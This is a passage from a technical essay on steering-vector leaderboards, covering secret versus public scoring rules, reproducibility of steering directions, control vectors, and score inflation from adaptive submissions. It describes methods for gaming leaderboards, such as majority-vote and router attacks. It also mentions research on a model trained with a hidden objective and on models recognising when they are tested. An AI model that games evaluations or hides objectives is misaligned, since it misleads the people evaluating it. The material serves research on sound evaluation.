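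They also argue that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions, but they allow that good classification may require secrecy in some cases. Outsiders can learn a leaderboard's hidden direction more easily than a bank's rule, because a leaderboard returns a number for each entry and a bank may return only yes or no.

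### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification* does not measure what happens when a firm designs a rule to withstand gaming and then hides it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study that case. The firm uses a rule f. Applicants see how f treated some other people, form an estimate f̂ and change their features to pass f̂. The price of opacity is

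err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

the firm's error rate when people respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that the firm would do better to publish.

People who change their features stop exactly where they think the boundary lies, so an estimate that is slightly too low can make all of them fail. In the school example, suppose the school keeps its bar of 200 books secret and families believe it is 195. Households with 101 to 194 books buy up to 195 and stop, and those with 195 to 199 think they have enough. The school rejects all of them, although they are all qualified and would have passed under a public rule. An estimate of 205 does much less harm, because only households with 101 to 105 books wrongly give up.

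Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which transparency must win. Let E be the group of people who get a different decision depending on whether they respond to f or to f̂. The price of opacity is positive if

P(E) > 2 · err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁

where f\* is the best possible public rule and ε₁ is the extra error of the rule the firm actually uses. The sum err(f\*, f\*) + ε₁ is thus the firm's error rate under transparency. Secrecy can correct a decision only for people whom the public rule would have misjudged, and their share cannot exceed that error rate. Everyone else in E gets a wrong decision because of the secrecy. If the public rule is wrong about 5% of people and E contains 12%, secrecy helps at most 5% and harms at least 7%, so the price is at least 2 percentage points.

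When the condition fails, the price of opacity can be positive or negative. Ghalme and colleagues found cases where it was negative, so the firm gained by hiding its rule.

A further test used 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper and simulated applicants. The loss from hiding the rule was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few decisions, and about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule. Hiding the rule mainly hurt people with few connections to other users, because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

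### Hiding the rule over repeated rounds

Operators can also keep changing a hidden rule, so that participants know only old versions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) analyse a decision-maker who judges one person per round and may update the rule each time. When the rule is hidden, people in the model respond to a weighted average of past rules, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly older rules lose weight.

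Hiding the current rule instead of revealing it multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ) in some cases and k_in in others. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10. This factor arises because people keep responding to the old rule after the decision-maker has found a better one, and mistakes continue until their memory of the old rule fades.

The number k_in is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same set of features. It matters because people who are unsure of the rule may move even when the move gains them nothing. The decision-maker then sees where they ended up but not where they started, and so learns less from each mistake. Shao and colleagues prove these results for methods that make no random choices, and assume that some available rule would judge everyone correctly if people knew it. A leaderboard operator cannot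 be sure that any steering direction meets that condition.

The result still matters to an operator who plans to replace a hidden direction every season. Competitors would keep using texts fitted to the previous vector, and whether that hurts them depends on how much the vector changed. Steering Arena changed its steering direction and layers between Seasons 2 and 3, and the ranking stayed almost the same, so hiding a change of that size would have protected very little.

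### Publishing a set of possible rules

There are options between full publication and full secrecy. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, let the decision-maker publish several possible classifiers and secretly choose one of them. They assume that people are risk-averse and change their features only if the change satisfies every classifier on the list. In a simulation with artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% with one published classifier, 94.5% with two and 99.2% with three. An intermediate amount of ambiguity generally gave the best results, because too much also discourages qualified people from making changes they need to pass.

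The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related scheme that releases information about a rule step by step. The aim is for qualified people to learn enough to pass before unqualified people learn enough to cheat.

A leaderboard operator could publish several candidate directions and score entries along one of them without revealing which. A cautious competitor would then look for a text that moves the state along all of them, which is harder than fitting one vector. This works only if competitors have to commit to their entries before they see any scores. Suppose the candidates are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). A text that shifts the state by (0.1, 0) scores 0.06 along the first and 0.08 along the second, so a single score reveals which one the operator uses. Competitors also may not be cautious, since someone who can submit many texts for free can target each candidate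 in turn.

### Where the theory fits a leaderboard, and where it fails

In strategic classification, a public rule can work well because changing to satisfy it has drawbacks. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a link to malware also defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when they estimated these drawbacks inaccurately and spammers gamed the system only a little.

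A text on a steering leaderboard exists only to be scored, so its author can replace a sentence with symbols without losing anything. When entries can be changed this freely, Jury, the player who sets the acceptance rule in Hardt and colleagues' game, can only accept everyone or reject everyone, because anyone can imitate an accepted entry. The only remaining obstacle is finding a high-scoring text, which depends on computing power rather than the quality of the entry. Competitors can run that search on their own machines if the operator publishes the scorer. Otherwise, every attempt runs on the operator's server.

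Model developers pay for training and may damage the model's other abilities. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyses a game in which developers divide investment among several capabilities. Each developer wants a high win rate against rivals at a low total cost, and developers differ in how efficiently they turn investment into each capability. This reverses the usual setting, in which individuals adapt to a deployed model. But a developer in this game can win more often only by building a more capable model, so the paper cannot show when gaming a leaderboard is a better strategy than improving the model.

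Their data suggest that the temptation to inflate scores is growing. On LM Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53% from July 2024 to September 2026. When the leaders are this close, a small artificial gain can change their order.

The case for transparency in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* is also weaker for a leaderboard. In that paper, hiding the rule does harm when qualified people have to adjust in order to pass and do so in the wrong way. A developer whose model already treats people well should not have to adjust anything, provided that the direction measures what it is named for, so an operator who hides the direction need not expect a loss like the one in the paper's loan data. Part of the argument still applies. The firm in the paper cannot predict how people will respond because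 it does not know what they believe about the rule. Similarly, an operator with a secret direction does not know which estimate of it competitors are using, and so has less idea what kind of exploit to look for.

Hiding a steering direction creates unequal knowledge, because whoever can make the most submissions learns it first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a comparable advantage on Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena). An undisclosed policy let a small group of companies test many model variants privately and publish only the best. Some developers of open models also received less than half as much data from the platform as their proprietary rivals. Publishing the direction would remove the advantage of learning it first, although competitors with more computing power could still search longer.

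Private scoring also makes results harder to check. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), which argues for sealed exams, concedes that closed benchmarks only delay overfitting and make it harder to understand why a score changed. Closed benchmarks also let developers experiment in private and report only their best results.

A published rule is harder to make robust on a leaderboard than in a school. The school in the example defends itself by raising its threshold, but a leaderboard has no threshold, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking. Hardt and colleagues' Jury also has examples with true labels to learn from, while an operator usually has no independent record of which entries really make a model kinder. To make the rule robust, the operator has to measure something harder to fake, such as movement along several directions at once.

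*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) offers a way to measure that kind of robustness. It treats a benchmark's datasets as voters and the models as candidates, then computes how many datasets a developer must train on to reach the top. A leaderboard that ranks by one steering direction has only that direction as a voter. If it used several sufficiently different directions, an entry would have to score well on more of them, and the operator could calculate how many before publishing anything.

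Secrecy may also work better if the hidden rule differs from the public one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports a simulation of 13 benchmarks under five arrangements, from fully public to fully private. In the fully private arrangement, the hidden tests weighted abilities differently from the public ones, and the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of 0.85. Private tests helped some benchmarks more than others, and the paper attributes their effect to this difference in weights. The simulation does not show that real benchmarks differ in this way.

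A cosine of 0.85 between the public and hidden steering vectors would be a mild check on a text whose whole effect lay along the public one, since the text would keep 85% of its score. But even the best entries on Steering Arena's June board made less than 3% of their total movement along the public vector, so their scores along a hidden one could depend heavily on the rest of their movement. The operator can find out only by scoring them.

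## What others need to reproduce a direction and its scores

The details an operator needs to include when publishing depend on what other people want to check. They may want to recompute a published score, derive the steering direction again, or test whether the leaderboard's conclusions hold on new data.

Recomputing a score requires the vector, the exact model, the test prompts and the scoring code, but not the seed pairs. If the numbers match, the operator ran the calculation as described, but the vector may still not represent the behaviour it is named after.

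An outsider needs the seed pairs and the full extraction procedure to derive the direction again, and ideally also the candidate directions that the operator rejected. If the resulting vector matches the published one, this confirms that the published direction came from the stated data.

Testing a conclusion on new data means writing new seed pairs and test prompts, and perhaps using another model. An outsider can do this with the ranked entries, a definition of the behaviour and the instructions for writing the pairs. This is the hardest check to pass, because a direction that tracks text length instead of the behaviour will give the same vector and scores whenever someone reruns the original files. Only new pairs whose two texts are equally long will reveal the error.

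### The publication list

| Item | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Model revision and numerical precision | Further training changes the direction, and rounding changes every activation slightly |
| Tokenizer and any chat template | The same text can become different tokens, and a template adds tokens of its own |
| Layer | Each layer has its own activations, and some programs count the embedding as layer 0 |
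| Token position | The last token and an average over all tokens can give different readings |
| Estimator and its settings | A probe's result depends on its training settings, and a principal component has no built-in sign |
| Projections removed, in order | Removing the same properties in another order can give another vector |
| Seed pairs | Others can rerun the recipe and look for unintended differences between the two sides |
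| Test prompts | The score is an average over these prompts |
| Normalisation | A cosine and a raw inner product can rank the same entries differently |
| Code version | Default settings change between versions |
| Raw scores for each prompt | They help locate a mismatch and show whether one prompt drives an average |

The name of a model family is not enough to reproduce a direction, because the direction can differ between training stages. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* derived directions at four training stages of OLMo 3 from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair worded like a test and the other like ordinary use. The directions from the three later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. The base model's direction had a cosine of only 0.72 with them in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Someone who downloads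 the chat model to check a direction from the base model will therefore get a different vector.

Layer numbers don't carry over between models either. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, steered two Gemma 2 models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one.

The token position can even reverse a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that, in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, readings at the last token separated test prompts from real-use prompts only in the first few layers. Readings averaged over all tokens also separated them in the middle and later layers, but with the opposite sign to what the seed pairs implied.

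The order of projections matters when the removed directions are not orthogonal. Suppose the uncorrected direction is proportional to (1, 1, 1), the length direction is (1, 0, 0) and the sentiment direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing length leaves (0, 1, 1). Removing sentiment from that gives (−0.48, 0.36, 1), which has a length component again. Removing both at once, by projecting out the plane they span, gives (0, 0, 1). A recipe containing only "we removed length and sentiment" fits both results.

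Anyone who wants to repeat a steering experiment also needs to know how the researchers scaled the vector. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* scaled it by the average length of the activations, which, according to its appendix, included those for padding, the filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long. If activations had an average length of 50 for real tokens and 10 for padding, the scale would be 50 for a batch without padding and 30 for a half-padded one. At the same nominal strength, the vector added would then be 40% shorter with the half-padded batch.

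Small numerical differences are harder to avoid. Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits, and rounding errors may vary because different hardware can add the numbers in a different order. A fixed software image removes part of this variation. The operator should still state how large a difference can be and still count as a match, because rounding alone can make two entries with nearly equal scores swap places.

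If the leaderboard also reports ratings of what the model writes, others need the generated texts and the judge's instructions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* had GPT-5.4 rate the same 3,000 responses from a fine-tuned OLMo model under two sets of instructions. With one set, GPT-5.4 found signs in 3.7% of responses that the model knew it was being tested, and with the other, in 66.8%. Under the looser instructions, it gave high ratings to responses that discussed the task or an assigned role without mentioning a test. An outsider could not have found this cause from the final percentages alone.

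### How many seed pairs make a stable direction

Someone who writes new seed pairs will not get the same vector, and the operator should know how much variation to expect. Braun and colleagues examined this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Directions computed from 5 to 30 randomly drawn examples varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99 with one another. Part of that agreement may come from the samples sharing examples, since each dataset has only 1,000.

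A short calculation, which is not from their paper, shows what the number of pairs has to be. Let ρ be the average cosine between the activation differences of two seed pairs. Assume that the differences have similar lengths and that each deviates from the common average independently, in many dimensions. The common part then makes up a share ρ of the squared length of each difference. Averaging n pairs keeps that part and shrinks the rest from 1 − ρ to (1 − ρ)/n. Two mean-difference directions from separate samples of n pairs therefore have a cosine of about

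ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Steering Arena used 135 pairs, which would give a cosine of 0.94 if ρ = 0.1 and 0.98 if ρ = 0.3. Ten pairs would give 0.53 and 0.81. An operator can calculate ρ from the seed pairs and publish it with them. The formula assumes that new pairs are of the same kind, so another author who understands "pro-human" differently could get a less similar direction.

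Agreement between the pairs' activation differences also predicts whether the direction works. Braun and colleagues ranked their datasets by how well steering changed the model's answers. In the six best, the individual differences pointed in much the same direction as their average, while in the six worst they were scattered, and some were at right angles to it. Steering also worked better where the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction represents poorly. Agreement doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended behaviour, because if every positive text is longer than its negative, the differences will agree closely but may reflect length.

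Braun and colleagues compared directions from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether it told the model to show the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. Cosines between pairs of these directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven formats still shifted the model towards the target answer on average, and none was clearly best.

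As with Padia's two directions, a replication can succeed despite a low cosine. But two vectors that steer equally well can rank a leaderboard's entries differently, so a replication should also include the correlation between the two rankings.

### Steering results across inputs and settings

An average effect doesn't show how often steering fails. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 14-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen 1.5. They added each direction at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed. They fitted a line to preference against strength and called its slope steerability. If one input has a slope of 3 and another has a slope of −1, the average of 1 suggests that steering worked, although it reduced the model's preference for the target answer on the second input.

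For several datasets, steering moved almost half the inputs away from the target answer. Braun and colleagues later found this effect in about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This is a strong reason to publish raw results for each prompt.

Tan and colleagues traced some of the variation to the answer format. Although they had balanced the answer letters in the training examples, some behaviours were easier to steer when the target was "A" and others when it was "B". A replication that uses only one answer order can therefore get a different result.

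Directions that worked well under the original prompts usually still worked when the prompts included added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other.

Researchers often tune the steering strength for each experiment, which makes a method look more reliable than it would be in use. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used separate data to choose one strength for each method, then kept it for every later test. It checked whether steering changed the intended behaviour, whether it damaged unrelated abilities, and whether it still worked after changes such as a role-play introduction, translation or encoded text. The tests covered four methods, eight behaviours and six models.

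On questions about hallucination, the mean-difference method raised the share of intended answers from 58% to 84% in Llama-2-7B-Chat but left it at 58% in the 13-billion-parameter version. Adding a role-play introduction to the prompts lowered the steered 7B model's average probability of the intended answer from 0.78 to 0.67. Without steering or the introduction, the average was 0.59. The introduction made almost no difference in Qwen 2.5, where steering had little effect even on ordinary prompts. These models are all several generations old, so the effect sizes may differ in current ones.

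Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods of steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the two Gemma 2 models, with up to 500 concepts. In the smaller model, the mean-difference method raised the expression of the target concept by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The gain was the same on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but relevance to the question fell by 0.61 points rather than 0.27, and fluency by 0.58 rather than 0.26. A replication that measured only the target concept would have missed these larger losses.

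Their test of sensitivity to the training data is a good example for operators to follow. They trained each method on five different samples of 24 labelled examples per concept and kept the random initialisation, steering strength and evaluation prompts fixed. They also turned off random sampling when the model wrote its answers, so any remaining variation came mainly from the choice of examples. Without these precautions, an operator could mistake ordinary variation in the model's writing for an unstable direction.

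### Controls a published direction should pass

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so a change in behaviour may have little to do with the direction's meaning. Researchers check this with control vectors. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared mean-difference directions with three kinds of control at 109 combinations of settings:

- vectors of the same length as the learned one;
- vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels;
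- vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned one did.

The learned directions moved the model towards the target behaviour by an average of 0.124, while all three controls stayed near zero, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the effect. Other directions might produce the same behaviour, and the paper does not claim that the learned one is unique.

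The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. *How Far Can You Steer?* sampled 20 control vectors for each comparison. A learned direction no better than the controls would still rank first among the 21 about 4.8% of the time (1 in 21). An operator who wants that chance below 1% needs at least 100 control vectors.

A fully random vector is an easy opponent, because activations vary strongly in only a small part of the space and a random vector lies mostly outside it. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore added two stricter kinds. One consists of random vectors within the eight dimensions where activations vary most. The other keeps the real pair differences dᵢ but gives each a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1:

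v = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ

A control vector made by giving each pair difference a random sign before averaging keeps the same texts and method of calculation, and is meant to remove only the consistent link with the behaviour. But *SteerCheck* points out that such a vector can remain close to the original direction. If all pair differences were identical, the random signs could only change the average's length or reverse it, so the control, scaled to length one, would be the original direction or its exact opposite.

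Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the cosine between a control vector and the original typically has magnitude √ρ, or 0.55 when ρ = 0.3, however many pairs there are. About half of these cosines are positive and half negative, so the controls' effects can average to zero even if each one steers the model noticeably. The operator should publish the result for every control vector as well as the average.

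A single random vector is not enough as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo towards or away from social events in stories and compared the results with one random direction. That random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, steering towards social events scored 23.7 points above the random direction, and steering away scored 17.8 points below it. Compared with the unsteered model, steering towards social events raised the measure by about 17 points and steering away lowered it by about 24. The learned direction clearly had its own effect, but whether it worked better towards or away from social events depends on the baseline.

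A direction that beats random vectors may still depend on the answer format. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), mean-difference directions had an average standardised effect of 4.9 compared with five random vectors of the same length. When the researchers reversed the answer labels, the average effect was about zero. The average effect was between 4.7 and 5.5 when the answers were written out or had arbitrary labels. A leaderboard's direction should therefore pass a test that changes the labels but not the meaning.

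*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* shows that the same direction can pass a control on one task and fail it on another. Its learned directions separated test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models. At the best layer, they correctly ordered a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, more than 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for random directions.

The researchers then asked whether the same readings predicted which responses would mention being tested. They took 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, generated three responses to each and correlated the readings with the judge's ratings. The highest correlation at any layer was below 0.19. It was lower than the figure for random directions in four of the six models, and higher in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and the smaller OLMo (0.159 against 0.124).

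The random figure was the highest of ten draws, so a learned direction that scored below it may still have beaten a typical random one. The models also rarely mentioned a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated zero, which left little variation to predict. The result therefore does not show that the directions were meaningless, but it does show that a direction's success at separating two kinds of prompt is no evidence that it predicts what a model will write about them.

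Steering four models in the test-like direction raised the average rating in three of them, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers report no random control for this experiment, and at full strength the added vector was as long as an average activation, so a general disturbance could explain the increase. Steering in the opposite direction had a smaller effect, which is evidence against that explanation. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether the effect is specific to this direction.

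Operators can apply the same controls to a leaderboard's scores by scoring every entry along directions computed from shuffled labels and comparing the rankings. If the leading entries score just as far from zero along many of those directions, the published direction explains little of their success.

### AxBench as an open release

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, provides most of what outsiders need for all three kinds of check. It includes training and test data, evaluation code, a leaderboard, and dictionaries of ready-made directions for thousands of concepts. The leaderboard compares steering methods, so each entry supplies its own directions.

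According to Yang and colleagues, AxBench covers 500 concepts and has a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but if any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent, relevant response without the concept therefore scores zero, and a method can't score well by filling its responses with the concept until they stop making sense.

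Wu and colleagues compared the judge with five people, who each rated 30 responses. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.58, about the same as the correlation among the people, which was 0.57. Both are only moderate, so small differences on the leaderboard are not very reliable.

Yang and colleagues used AxBench's open files to test its conclusions more widely. They kept its concept list, prompt templates and judge, generated new training pairs with another language model, and added measures of side effects such as lost knowledge, weaker reasoning and social bias. Some recent steering methods beat a plain prompt on AxBench's score, but every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also had worse side effects.

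That result depends on how much weight each side effect gets, so they recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The new study uses the same judge and concepts as AxBench, so any flaw in those could affect both sets of results.

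### Closed models

Outsiders cannot recompute a closed model's score, even from a complete release, because they cannot record the model's activations. At most, they can repeat the method on an open-weight model and see whether the conclusion holds there.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described an auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective its trainers gave it. The model was a version of Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not release, so outside researchers could not try their own methods on its activations. Anthropic's researchers later trained a similar model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and released it for others to study.

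Outsiders can use the rebuilt model to test whether an auditing method can find a hidden objective, to derive steering directions, and to check each other's results. They cannot use it to confirm a number measured in the original model, and a method that works in one model may fail in the other.

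## How repeated submissions and public test items inflate scores

A reproducible score can still be too high. Rerunning the leading entry on the same test prompts will give the same number, but the entry may lead partly because those prompts happen to suit it. The more entries people try, the more the top score is likely to owe to luck. The inflation grows when competitors use earlier scores to choose their next entries, or when developers train models on the test items. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary machine-learning leaderboards, which score prediction models on examples with known answers.

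### The best of many equally good entries

On a leaderboard that scores texts, an entry's true score is the average shift it would cause over all the prompts the operator might have chosen. The measured score has some error because it uses only a sample of those prompts, such as Steering Arena's 16 test prompts. The standard error is the typical size of this error, and it equals the standard deviation of the shifts across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

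Suppose k entries have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors. The probability that one entry's error exceeds t standard errors falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). The largest of the k errors should therefore lie near the point where k · exp(−t²/2) = 1, which gives

t = √(2 ln k)

With 618 entries, as in Season 2 of Steering Arena, the winner's score exceeds its true score by at most 3.6 standard errors on average, and by about 3.1 if the errors are normal. If an entry's shifts had a standard deviation of 0.02 between prompts, the standard error would be 0.005, and the top scorer among 618 equally good entries would score up to 0.018 above its true score on average. That is almost half the score of the season's best readable entry, 0.0403.

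Real entries differ in quality, so luck explains only part of the leader's lead. If the true scores are also normally distributed, luck accounts for an expected share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the leader's lead over the average entry, where σ is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true scores. This share is one half when σ and τ are equal.

An operator can also calculate how many test items would keep every score accurate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from Hoeffding's bound, a standard result. If competitors fix k entries before anyone draws the test items, and each item's result lies between 0 and 1, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of items. Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(40k)/(2ε²).

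| Fixed entries | Limit on the winner's average inflation, in standard errors | Items needed for an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 10,400 |
| 618 | 3.6 | 12,600 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 16,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 21,900 |

Going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises the number of test items needed by only 56%, so the number of entries matters little as long as nobody learns from the scores. The number of test items matters much more. With 16 prompts and 618 entries, the bound guarantees only that scores are within 0.56 of their true values on a scale from 0 to 1. The true errors are usually far smaller, because the bound allows for entries whose results vary across the whole scale between prompts. If the operator publishes each entry's 16 per-prompt shifts, anyone can estimate the standard error directly.

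In both formulas, k is the number of entries that people tried, including those they scored themselves with a public scorer. If a competitor tries a million texts and submits only the best, the expected inflation of the submitted score is the value for k = 1,000,000.

### Why learning from scores breaks the calculation

Adaptive reuse means choosing later entries based on earlier scores on the same test. Hoeffding's bound then no longer applies directly, because it adds up the risk over a list of entries fixed before the test items were chosen. When a competitor reacts to scores, the list has to include every entry they might submit after any possible sequence of scores. Even if the server returns only "better" or "worse", 20 answers can lead to more than a million different next entries. The number of test items the bound requires grows with the logarithm of the number of possible entries,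 and therefore in proportion to the number of answers.

Blum and Hardt show how a competitor can exploit this without knowing anything about the task. The hidden test is a list of n answers, each 0 or 1, and an entry is a list of guesses. The competitor proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score better than chance.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

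Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The gain in accuracy grows as √(k/n). In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. By a normal approximation, 1,000 submissions would bring the final entry to about 61% accuracy on those 4,000 labels, whereas the best of 1,000 random lists would reach about 53%. The final entry would still be right on only about half of the other 8,000 labels.

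The attack adapts only once, in its last step. Steering Arena's optimised strings came from a search that adapted at every step.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell competitors less. Their method, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Compute the new entry's error rate on the hidden test.
2. If it is below the best published rate by more than a fixed step η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
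3. Otherwise, show the old best rate again.

If the step is 0.01 and the best error rate so far is 0.30, an entry with an error rate of 0.295 is reported as 0.30. An entry at 0.284 is reported as 0.28, which becomes the new best.

The best rate can fall by 0.01 at most about 100 times, however many entries a competitor submits. Between improvements, the competitor learns only that an entry wasn't clearly better. Few sequences of answers are therefore possible, which keeps the list of entries the competitor might submit short enough for the bound to work. The worst-case error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). When the server returns exact scores, the random-guess attack produces an error on the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n).

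The Ladder's guarantee requires too many test items to be useful for a small leaderboard. For a total error of 0.04 and 95% confidence, the theorem gives almost 700,000 items for 1,000 submissions and about 1.1 million for a million submissions. The Ladder did much better in the simulated attack with 4,000 labels, where its score stayed within the error expected from the best of k random lists.

That simulation used a version of the Ladder with no preset step size. It compares the new entry with the previous best on each item, takes the standard deviation s of the differences, and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n. Hard items are often hard for both entries, so comparing item by item cancels out this shared difficulty. The test is lenient, with a significance level of about 0.15, and Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because the entries depend on earlier scores.

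They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The Ladder changed only a few positions in the top ten. After a correction for multiple tests, only two of the next nine entries differed significantly from the leader, so most of the order at the top was uncertain under either method.

A competitor with several accounts can weaken the Ladder, because each account receives its own sequence of answers. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the board instead of one for each team, so the operator doesn't need to know who owns which account.

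On a steering leaderboard, the Ladder works only if competitors cannot calculate the scores themselves. If the vector is secret, the Ladder also makes the vector harder to recover from scores. With scores between 0 and 0.11 and a step of 0.005, one account would see at most about 22 different scores, while a competitor needs 5,120 exact scores to solve for the whole vector. This would also hurt honest competitors, who couldn't see whether a small change to their text had helped.

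The Ladder addresses only overfitting to the test prompts. Its guarantee covers scores on fresh prompts measured along the same direction. A text that exploits the direction itself can still improve its score under the Ladder, since the gain also holds on fresh prompts.

### Leaderboards that publish several scores

The Ladder limits feedback because only one entry can be best at a time. If a leaderboard measures several things and lets users decide how much each counts, many entries can be best at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines how much more competitors can then learn.

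Suppose three entries each have two scores, where higher is better: A has (0.9, 0.1), B has (0.6, 0.6) and C has (0.1, 0.9). On a board that ranks by the average, A scores 0.5 and B takes the lead with 0.6. C also averages 0.5, which doesn't beat B, so the Ladder would reveal nothing about C. If users can choose the weights, C becomes the leader for anyone who puts all the weight on the second score, and the board has to reveal C's result.

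Allouah and Duchi count how many entries can become the best one after another, each by a set margin and under some weighting of the criteria. This number can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. A competitor can make every new entry the best under some weighting, and then learn something about the hidden test from each one.

With a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. The faster growth occurs even if the leaderboard shows only which entry is approximately best.

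The result is much milder if users can compare entries on only one criterion at a time. With 15 criteria, scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, the leaderboard can have at most 151 successive leaders. The number of items then reaches the √k rate only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the problem arises on real benchmarks by attacking four collections of language-model results (HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard). They divided each benchmark's items into three parts. They used the first only to choose two models with complementary weaknesses, used the second as the leaderboard's test, and kept the third hidden until the end.

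They then created thousands of routers, each of which used a random rule to send each question to one of the two models. The routers added no new ability. They submitted the same routers in the same order to two kinds of leaderboard. One revealed a router's average score only if it set a new record. The other revealed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. The attacker then built a final router that followed the majority vote of the rules that had done well.

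Allouah and Duchi repeated this 250 times per benchmark and recorded the largest gap in each run between the best published average and the best average on the held-out items. The 90th percentile of these gaps, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 8.36 percentage points with task scores and 4.14 points with a single score.

The final router often ranked first among the original models on the leaderboard's items but never on the held-out ones. It was this kind of false winner in 95.2% of runs with task scores and 48.5% of runs with a single score. The single-score figure ranged from 0.8% on HELM Lite to 76% on LiveBench, so publishing only new records did not reliably prevent false winners either.

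Requiring a larger improvement before publishing a score reduced false winners. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point lowered them to 66.8% with task scores and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins eventually did harm because they also hid real improvements.

These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Their findings are still relevant to steering leaderboards. Steering Arena's seed pairs cover 15 value axes, and an operator might publish a score for each axis so that visitors could weigh empathy against privacy, or a score for each test prompt to help outsiders locate errors. Either would give competitors far more feedback than a single average. The theory doesn't specify how many criteria it takes before this feedback becomes a problem, but HELM Capabilities has only five, and task scores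 produced a false winner there in 93.2% of runs.

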